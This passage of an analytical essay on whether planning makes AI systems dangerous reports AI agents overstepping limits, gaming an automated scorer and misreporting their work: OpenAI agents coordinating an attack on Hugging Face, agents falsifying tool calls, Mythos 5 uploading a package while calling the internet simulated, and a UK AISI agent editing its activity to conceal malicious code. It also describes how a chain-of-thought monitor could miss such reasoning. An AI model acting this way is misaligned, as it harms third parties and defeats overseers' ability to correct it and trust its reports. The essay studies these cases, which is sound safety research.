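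The new agents could not have read the old messages. They had similar impossible tasks and a similar shared system, and they may have learned the habit in training, where OpenAI says agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May. Either way, the problem came back after a repair, although no agent had planned for its return. The harm resisted correction because of the conditions that produced the agents.

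Some of the agents interfered with evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. The tests were small, and the agents' reasoning about tampering concerned the automated scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely about hiding from people. This is some evidence about their motives, but a falsified transcript can mislead a human reader whatever the agent's motive.

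The agents also expressed doubts, but these seldom changed what they did. Many wrote that the attack was outside the task, and one refused to take part. Another asked for the group's consent before emailing a dataset's owner, and dropped the idea when an agent vetoed it as social engineering. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans, but none that tried to do so.

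Stopping the agents worked. A large share of those on the message board shut down at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process killed them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working and simply waited.

Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning in its own four incidents, but no attempt to conceal evidence. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions.

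Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it was real, but no less likely to continue. When told outright that the host was live, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

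Correction can therefore fail without the model hiding anything. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads chains of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it.

The UK AISI case did involve concealment. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. This is much closer than anything in Anthropic's four cases to Carlsmith's picture of an agent that works against the clean-up crew. Even so, UK AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert, and no agent had tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems.

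It is hard to know how far a mistaken belief that the situation was simulated explains the conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK test and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

### Planning and awareness without incident

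People use language-model agents very widely for programming and office work, and reports of comparable attacks in ordinary use are rare. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack, and UK AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Ordinary use has still caused some trouble, however. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, to make him accept code he had rejected from it.

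Rates varied enormously even within the tests. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, about one run in 23,500. The rate among runs that were actually online must be higher, and the search missed a fourth incident. At UK AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. Of the 533 OpenAI agents active on the message board as the Hugging Face attack grew, more than 90% joined in. Cheating can spread between agents, so those 533 decisions were far from independent.

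Nearly all of these agents could plan, and they at least roughly understood how credentials, computing resources and supervision affected their tasks. Yet the share of runs in which they did harm ranged from a tiny fraction to nearly all, which suggests that planning and strategic awareness are not enough to make a system do harm. Circumstances made a large difference, especially an impossible task combined with internet access and poor monitoring.

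Training also mattered. In Anthropic's replication of a test that could not be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. UK AISI separately found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, but more capable models did not cheat more often. It attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them.

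A defender of the criterion can reply that "dangerous" describes what a system might do, so a system can be dangerous even if it causes no harm on most days. The incidents support this weaker claim. They also show why a low rate is only limited reassurance, since one run in 23,500 would still mean about 43 in a million. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That fear is about what more capable agents could do in similar circumstances, and millions of uneventful runs by today's agents are little evidence of that.

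## People as strategic planners who rarely cause catastrophe

Agents in cybersecurity tests are a small and odd sample of strategic planners. People are a much larger one, and a critic of the planning criterion can build a short argument on them:

1. Nearly every adult makes plans and carries them out.
2. Nearly every adult understands what money, rank or public office would let them do, and plans accordingly.
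3. Almost no adult causes a catastrophe.
4. So planning with strategic awareness is not enough to make something dangerous.

The premises are true, and the conclusion follows if "dangerous" means likely to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's third condition, advanced capability, excludes ordinary people, just as it excluded Garfinkel's couch potato. But that doesn't settle why people are so safe. If people are safe because of their character, AI developers can try to reproduce it, but if they are safe because they are weak, a stronger planner may behave quite differently.

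Carlsmith thinks power-seeking depends on how a planner's abilities, goals and circumstances combine, and that almost everyone seeks some power in some circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the work is long and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He notes that the most powerful human actors are groups with technology, such as countries and corporations. An unaided person might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. A fairer comparison for an AI system with thousands of copies may therefore be a country, except that human abilities and values constrain countries.

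### Equals who need one another

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining forces with others. Anthropology supports this for small groups. In 1993, Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of dozens of small-scale societies and found that their members commonly restrained would-be bosses by mocking, deserting and occasionally killing them. But when one side has had much better weapons, it has often used them. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro's 168 men captured the Inca emperor in front of his army and killed thousands of his attendants.

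People could not rely on rough equality of ability to protect them from an AI system that outperforms the best humans at strategy or hacking. AI systems might still check one another if several developers had systems of similar strength with different goals. Copies of a single model are less likely to do so because they share faults.

Even Pizarro needed thousands of local allies to conquer the Inca Empire, and a ruler who loses the cooperation of others usually falls. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2008) compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. They counted 53% of the nonviolent campaigns as successes, compared with 26% of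 the violent ones, and think this is partly because nonviolent campaigns more easily win over the other side's soldiers and officials.

Copying probably weakens this limit more than any of the others. A system that can run a thousand copies of itself doesn't have to recruit a thousand officers. The copies might not cooperate, but some of the OpenAI agents described earlier volunteered for experiments likely to wreck their own runs, which few soldiers would do so readily. AI systems still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, but Carlsmith points out that a more automated economy would give power-seeking systems infrastructure that relies less on humans.

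### Short lives and modest goals

Mortality limits individuals much more than the groups they lead, though a ruler's death can end a great deal of harm. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, but the Soviet regime survived. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016) studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime outlasted the dictator in 92% of cases.

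A model's weights don't age, but a single run of a present-day agent usually lasts hours or days, and developers often replace a model within a year or two. Whether an AI system would make long-term plans to gain power depends mainly on whether it has goals for anything that happens after its run ends.

Most people want things they can get without much power, and many work less once they have more money. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish lottery winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 kronor for every 100 they won. Some groups have limited ambitions too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

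Developers can give AI systems modest goals, such as fixing one bug and stopping, but it can be hard to be certain that even an easy goal has been achieved. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they were unsure that their answers would count. Most people would have submitted their answers despite that uncertainty and done nothing more.

### Conscience and law

In the dictator game, one person decides alone how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. Christoph Engel (2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred papers and found that people gave away 28% on average, although about 36% gave nothing. Many people will therefore give up money for a stranger without any threat of punishment. Those who won't still don't cause catastrophes. Jeremy Coid and colleagues (2009) estimated that 0.6% of adults in Great Britain are psychopaths, which would be a few hundred thousand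 people, but nearly all of them lack the means to do large-scale harm, whatever they want.

Some researchers find it reassuring that AI systems inherit no social motives from evolution. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that humans seek dominance because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems have no such history. Carlsmith replies that their argument neglects instrumental convergence. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI players of hide-and-seek learned to seize and lock boxes and ramps, though they earned rewards only for hiding or finding. This is limited evidence, since the game seems to have been designed to test whether the players would learn to use tools.

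Training might still teach AI systems not to consider harmful plans, as upbringing perhaps does for people. Garfinkel suggested to Carlsmith that people rarely consider murder as a means to their goals, perhaps because others have taught them not to. Carlsmith answered that murder seldom serves people's goals anyway, given their other values and the likely consequences. He expects people to consider it more often in violent, lawless places where it does serve their goals.

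Montreal's police went on strike on October 7, 1969. That day, robbers hit six banks and crowds looted about a hundred shops. Fear of the police had evidently restrained some people, but most residents stole nothing, so something else had also kept them honest.

Deterrence works on planners that expect to be caught and want to avoid punishment. Nobody can jail a program, but its operators can shut it down or retrain it. That threat deters only a system that cares about what happens afterwards, and such a system also has a reason to prevent the shutdown or retraining.

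### Coups and unchecked rulers

If weakness keeps most people harmless, people with more power should do more harm. Coups test this because the plotters usually already command soldiers or hold high office. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, defined as illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a country's leader. In 227 of them, just under half, the plotters took power and held it for at least a week. With about 150 countries, 457 attempts is roughly one per country every 20 years.

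Officers who expect a coup to fail mostly don't attempt one, so the high success rate doesn't mean that a randomly chosen general has an even chance of taking over. John Londregan and Keith Poole (1990) estimated that coups were 21 times as likely to overthrow governments in the poorest countries they studied as in the richest. Officers in rich countries probably have more to lose and fewer soldiers who would follow them, which presumably explains the gap better than greater virtue would.

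Few coups cause as much harm as some unchecked rulers have. Soviet secret police records list 681,692 executions in 1937 and 1938, at the height of Stalin's purges. Stalin depended on the Communist Party, yet 98 of the 139 members and candidates elected to its Central Committee in 1934 were arrested and shot. In Cambodia, between 1.5 and 2 million people out of nearly 8 million died under Pol Pot's Khmer Rouge from 1975 to 1979. Both harms were hard for the people who suffered them to correct. Stalin wound down his purges himself, and it took a Vietnamese invasion to remove Pol Pot.

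Pol Pot taught at a private school in Phnom Penh before he took power, and his students remembered him as gentle and persuasive. Whatever his character, he could not have killed a million people as a teacher. Lack of opportunity therefore explains better than character why billions of people never do harm on that scale.

Lack of opportunity may help explain why most people never cause a catastrophe, but it explains much less about what people do once they have the opportunity. George Washington resigned his command in 1783, when he might have used the army to hold on to power, and most dictators have not killed a fifth of their population. Rulers are also an unusual sample, since people who badly want power are more likely to get it. The rulers who did kill on that scale show that some strategic planners cause catastrophe when nobody can stop them, but not that most would.

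### The power-seeking theorems

People share a biology and a history, so their record can't establish what planners with arbitrary goals would do. Several researchers have tried to answer that question mathematically, and the best-known result is from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. They prove that, under most ways of assigning rewards, states with more options give an agent at least as much power as states with fewer.

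A simplified version shows why. An agent can switch itself off for good, or enter a room with two spots and stay in whichever it prefers. The off state and the two spots have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the highest reward is in the room, so most orders favour staying on.

A case for catastrophe also requires that the rewards developers actually give their systems resemble a random assignment, and that agents that avoid being switched off also take control from humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes both claims. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. In their sense of "power", an agent that values being off most could seek power by shutting itself down.

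He also doubts that counting states predicts behaviour. Suppose a designer replaces the off state with Dreamland, a set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the best of the 12 is in Dreamland for ten-twelfths of the assignments. By the earlier reasoning, most agents would now choose to count sheep, which would give developers an easy fix. If a clever agent would instead notice that the dream states are much alike, then counting states does not reliably predict its choice.

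Thorstad makes a similar point about values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to these two acts would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more swaps that favour crime. These possible swaps don't make him more likely to commit a crime, because his values weren't assigned at random.

Thorstad raises the same problem for an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which divides the universe into regions. Their agent strips resources from any region it doesn't care about if they are useful elsewhere, and from a region it does care about if the gain is large enough. For example, if the best and worst states of the human region differ by 10 points in the agent's scoring, the agent will strip that region to gain 11 points elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since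 he grinds coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare. But the same theorem implies that the agent will move resources into the human region if its designers give that region a high enough weight.

These objections work against anyone who treats the theorems as forecasts. They don't settle how well developers can control what their systems value, and Thorstad is more optimistic about that than the evidence allows. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. But Mythos 5's conduct in the recreated UK test shows that a model can give the right answer about a case and still act otherwise. Attacking a software maintainer is still far less serious than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that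 no known example of faulty goals comes close to that.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants more to the other side. He accepts that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, might have any desires at all, and asks what she would probably do. His argument rests on three assumptions:

- Sia always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
- Nobody has any reason to expect her to prefer one possible world to another, and how much she likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes the rest.
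- She can care about how she reaches an outcome, so calculating pi after seizing power and calculating pi without doing so count as different worlds.

It follows that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, such as seizing power and leaving people alone. With three or more options, and slightly stronger assumptions, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Gallow sees no general reason why gaining resources or technology would leave less to chance.

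Decisions with several steps introduce two more biases, one of which is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia will get prize A if she changes her desires, but can choose between A and B if she keeps them. She is then comparing one world with the better of two others. If all three are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, though Gallow claims only a tendency to do so.

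The other bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose a game offers Sia five prizes, one a day, and ends when she takes one. Each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is an 80% chance that she waits on the first day. Critics of Gallow can use this example against his result about pairs of options. The five complete plans are equally likely, but four of them begin with waiting. Similarly, if most plans for most goals begin with getting resources, Sia will probably get resources.

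Gallow replies that having more choices does not mean having more power or safety. Suppose Sia can either stop safely, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible choices, so random desires make her more likely to play, even though stopping is safer. Eliminating humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents create many of the decisions she would face. Gallow calls the convergence thesis "mostly false" and says that even its true parts give only weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

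Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful from what an agent will pursue. A billion dollars would help him, but he values his time more, so he doesn't try to become a billionaire. Some people reply that seeking power would have fewer drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about its desires. His objection is only half right, because greater ability can reduce the time a plan takes and the chance that it fails, whatever the agent wants.

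The assumption about random desires is easier to attack. In an online reply to critics, Gallow agreed that this was the place to object, but asked which other distribution they would use. Tarsney also assumes ignorance about an agent's goals, but his agents care only about final outcomes, not how they reach them, which explains much of the disagreement. If money or computing power would improve such an agent's odds of every outcome it might want, the agent will almost certainly choose to gain more, and will accept at least a small risk to do so. Gallow's Sia might refuse simply because she dislikes the worlds in which she gains more.

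Tarsney cannot always rank an agent's options by power. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can either rule one out and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it rules one out | Chance of success if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
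| Only one particular outcome | 33% | 50% |

Nobody can predict which kind of power an agent will choose without knowing how easy it is to please. An agent that is easy to please will want the power to prevent things, while one that is hard to please will want the power to make things happen.

Near-absolute power suits both kinds, which explains why Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a real chance of getting it. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be plenty to worry about. In a world like ours, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing it is risky and rules out a quiet private life. His theory is little help in predicting what an agent will do under those conditions, and nearly all the evidence of human restraint comes from people living under them.

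## Reflexive policies that act without looking ahead

Chess engines and people show that a system can plan without being dangerous. Reflexive policies are the simplest test cases for whether a system must plan to be dangerous. They are fixed mappings from situations to actions, and they don't compare future outcomes when they act.

A lookup table is the purest example of a policy that acts without looking ahead. A table for a traffic light might list a colour for every combination of hour and number of waiting cars. The controller finds the matching row and shows its colour. A trained neural network with fixed weights can work in much the same way, except that it also produces answers for situations nobody listed.

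### Repeating what worked

Model-based methods predict what each action would lead to. Model-free methods reinforce whatever has worked before. The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The program keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, as an estimate of the total reward that will follow. After each step it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and updates the number:

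Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

α sets how fast the numbers change, γ makes later rewards count for less, and "max" is the highest number available in the new situation. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for reaching its charger, which it can reach from the kitchen through the hall. All the numbers start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

- First trip, hall to charger: 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 5
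- Second trip, kitchen to hall: 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

The robot now favours leaving the kitchen for the hall, although nothing in its memory records that the hall leads to the charger. With more trips, the two numbers approach 10 and 9. They are in a sense estimates of the future, but they contain no information about what will happen. If someone moves the charger to the bedroom, a robot with a map can plan a new route as soon as the map is corrected. The Q-learner keeps visiting the empty spot until enough unrewarded trips have lowered its numbers, or indefinitely if its training has ended.

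### A table that copies a planner

Suppose someone works out what a dangerous planner would do in every situation it could face, including every attempt to shut it down, and stores the answers in a table. A system that only looks up its actions in this table would behave exactly like the planner and do the same harm. If behaviour causes the harm, planning at the moment of action can't be necessary for danger.

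In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine, which takes its replies from a table of sensible conversations, to argue that behaviour alone does not make something intelligent. His argument does not resolve the puzzle about danger, because an attack does its victims the same harm whether or not the attacker is a lookup table.

The argument is valid, but nobody could build the table. The Syzygy tables, which chess players use for endgames, cover every position with up to seven pieces and take up about 18 terabytes. Each extra piece has multiplied the size by more than a hundred. The full game has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions, while all the data people have stored comes to about 10^23 bytes. An agent in the open world would need a row for every possible history of observations.

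*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this into a test. A lookup table grows with each input it covers, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. Even with optimal compression, a table of N distinct inputs and N distinct outputs needs at least 2N × log₂(2N) bits. For 1,000 inputs that is about 22,000 bits, so a shorter program that gets all 1,000 right cannot be just a table. It could still combine a smaller table with computation, as most software does.

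Something also has to produce the table's rows. Programs fill in endgame tables by working backwards from checkmate, and the imaginary table's rows would have to be copied from a planner. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* is the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must have an agent's internal structure, which usually includes some kind of search. One conjecture is that the structure must exist either in the system or in the process that produced it. If true, this would support a weaker form of the planning criterion, which requires only that planning occur at some point before the harm. Inspectors who look only at the finished system could then miss the planning.

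Evolution can also produce reflexive policies without foresight. A digger wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. When the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a little way off during the inspection, the wasp brought it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported getting the same result about forty times, although wasps from another colony soon dropped the routine.

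The wasp illustrates the last difference between a table and a planner, which is how they behave in situations that the table's source never covered. A table with fewer rows than there are possible inputs must behave differently from the planner on some of them. Only a complete table would match the planner on every input, and Carlsmith's standard would count that table as a planner, because treating it as one would predict its behaviour perfectly. The lookup-table argument therefore refutes the claim that a dangerous system must run a planning procedure as it acts, but Carlsmith doesn't make that claim.

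### Chess without search

Neural networks make it practical to copy a planner approximately. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this with the chess engine Stockfish in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position from 10 million Lichess games, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of almost 9,000 days of computing on a single machine. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. To choose a move, the program scores every legal move with the network and plays the one with the highest score, without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

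The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorisation can't explain this, because fewer than 2% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data. In fast (blitz) games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other bots.

Some of its weaknesses came directly from the lack of a plan. Stockfish's estimates had counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network wasn't trained to prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five. It could switch winning lines from one move to the next, and it sometimes ended up with a draw or even a loss. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in completely winning positions. The network also received only the current board as input, so it couldn't avoid draws by repetition.

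*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* disputed the word "grandmaster", and the DeepMind researchers replied that their bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) still avoids the label because nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where players have time to calculate.

Later networks are stronger. *Chessformer* (2026) describes one that learned from the search results of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. It chose each move in a single pass and was rated 2374 in a tournament where the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2299. It also used less than a fiftieth of that network's computation per move.

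Miłosz and colleagues tested the same network on positions with a forced checkmate and counted a position as solved only if every move kept the mate.

| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The network does worse on longer mates mainly because the right first move depends on events further ahead. The extra chances to slip explain little of the decline, since a network that found every move as reliably as it finds a mate in one would still get five in a row right more than 99% of the time. Further training by self-play, also without search, raised its success rate on mates in four to about 81%. Training on puzzles alone improved puzzle scores more but lowered the network's rating in ordinary play by about 260 points.

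Search still improves play a lot. Ruoss and colleagues also tested an older Leela network, which rated 2292 when it played its preferred move and 2858 when it guided a search of 400 simulations. At that gap, the version with search would take about 96% of the points against the version without it.

### Planning found inside the networks

Leela's network appears to do something like the internal simulation that Carlsmith suggested to Garfinkel, so these networks may not show how far reflexes can go. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined positions with one clearly best line of play. It found that altering the network's representation of a square had an unusually large effect on its choice of current move when the player's following move would land on that square. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found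 that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

This look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move appeared partway through, but another move replaced it in the final layers. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. In these puzzles the look-ahead was working normally, and when the researchers pushed the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of them. Carlsmith requires that a planner's model drive what it does, and in these positions a learned habit overrode the model.

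The clearest evidence of planning in a model-free system comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent whose designers had given it no world model and no search procedure. Its network does have internal loops, and runs three rounds of computation before each action. Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in four ways:

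1. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity at each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.
2. They watched the routes change. The network extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that was blocked.
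3. They made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level. The routes improved during the wait.
4. They edited the activity to represent a longer route than the agent would normally take. In the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way round in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of the same size managed 27.8% and 4.1%.

The edits matter most because they show that the routes help cause the agent's behaviour. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later worked out much of the mechanism by which such a network builds its routes. The agent also passes something like Garfinkel's test, since it gets better at a level by thinking, without new experience. "Model-free" describes how people designed and trained the agent, but is a poor guide to what it learned. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in one other simple game, but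 leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question mathematically and prove that any sufficiently general agent must have learned a model of its environment. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, the agent can see all of it, and every state is reachable from every other.
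- People can give the agent goals of up to n steps in sequence, or let it satisfy either of two such sequences.
- On every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

Anyone who can query the agent can therefore estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result. For example, suppose a robot is about to push a sticky door 100 times and must first choose between two goals, that the door opens at most 30 times or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the more likely goal. Repeating the question with thresholds of 40, 50 and so on shows where the robot's choice flips, which reveals roughly how often the door opens.

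If the true probability is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the true probability if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and within 2.4 points at 1,001 steps. An agent therefore needs a better model to handle longer goals, even if it often fails. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method also worked on agents that failed some goals completely, as long as they did well on average.

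An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a world model from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. A finite agent can also remain ignorant of very rare events. The original proof did not cover environments that the agent sees only partly, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to them.

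The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but Richens and colleagues are clear that it doesn't show that the agent plans with that model. A complete lookup table, with a row for every goal and history, would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. An outsider could extract a world model from the table, even though looking up an action never involves using that model. But nobody can build such a table, so in practice a system can't be reliably good at many long tasks in an environment without having learned how the environment works.

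### AlphaStar and the "close enough" standard

AlphaStar is harder to classify than any of these because it carries out strategies that last for many minutes, yet chooses its actions directly from what it observes and remembers, without explicit search. DeepMind first trained it to imitate human StarCraft II players, then improved it by reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

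Carlsmith is unsure whether AlphaStar plans. People might have expected StarCraft to require high-level planning, just as they might expect a squirrel to plan when it buries nuts for the winter. More generally, he thinks people have a poor record when they claim that an AI system will need some ability because humans use it for the same task.

One of AlphaStar's defeats looks like the wasp's routine. In January 2019 the professional player Grzegorz Komincz repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and out again, and each time AlphaStar marched its army home to chase them. This blunder is weak evidence that AlphaStar acts without looking ahead, since planners make mistakes too. Probes and edits like those Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban would be better evidence.

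Carlsmith's standard does not require deciding whether every system plans. He values planning mainly as a way to get results in complex, unfamiliar environments that leave little room for trial and error, and a bid for power would be most worrying in those same conditions. Suppose a policy with no visible search breaks into an unfamiliar kind of network, identifies which accounts matter there, and changes its approach when defenders block it. The best way to predict its next move would be to consider its goals and the information it has, so it would probably count as a planner. A policy using a fixed trick that happens to work in new places, such as copying every password it finds, would be an exception.

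A policy that fails the standard can still kill people in the situations it covers. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system that pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty readings triggered the system on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. On the first flight the pilots countered it more than 20 times, but it kept pushing the nose down. By the definition used here, this harm resisted correction, even though the system did no planning. But the system could not get around measures outside its narrow range. The day before the first crash, another crew on the same aircraft had survived the fault by switching off the motor the system relied on, and regulators grounded the fleet after the second crash.

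## Trading algorithms and flash crashes

While the 737 MAX crashes involved one fixed policy acting on faulty readings, financial markets contain thousands of automated policies that react to one another. Together they can do damage even when each works as its designers intended. The best-known case is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about 36 minutes. The program that regulators blamed for triggering the crash did no planning, so the crash is a possible false negative for the planning criterion.

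### The selling program

That afternoon a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. These contracts gain or lose value with the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the total number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

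Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account of what followed. It comes from a joint report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In New York time, the main events were:

- **2:32 p.m.** The program starts selling in a market that is already volatile and short of buyers.
- **2:32 to 2:45.** It sells about 35,000 contracts, and the price of the futures falls 5.1%.
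- **2:45:28.** Buyers' standing offers cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's computers automatically stop trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. The price steadies and then climbs 6.4% in 23 minutes.
- **3:08.** The futures are back near their level before the drop.

The program was an almost purely reflexive policy that used the last minute's trading volume to set how many contracts to sell. It also fails Carlsmith's looser standard, because treating it as a planner would have led to the wrong prediction. A planner trying to get a good price would have slowed down as the price fell. On May 6 the program finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous 12 months, the same company had sold 75,000 contracts using human traders and programs that considered price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

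### How trading volume drove the selling

The rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. It often is, but volume also includes trades between people who don't intend to keep what they buy.

Suppose 10,000 contracts are traded in one minute, and the program sells 900 in the next. Fast traders buy some of these and pass them back and forth among themselves, which raises the volume to 30,000. The program now sells 2,700 contracts, although no new buyer has come. If long-term investors buy 1,000 contracts a minute, they can absorb 900 but not 2,700. The other 1,700 end up with traders who want to get rid of them, which adds to the volume again.

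A little algebra shows when this gets out of hand. Say that other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it will sell this many in the next:

0.09 × (10,000 + m × S)

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Program's sales per minute once they settle |
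|---|---|
| 1 | about 990 |
| 5 | about 1,640 |
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 12 | they never settle, but grow every minute |

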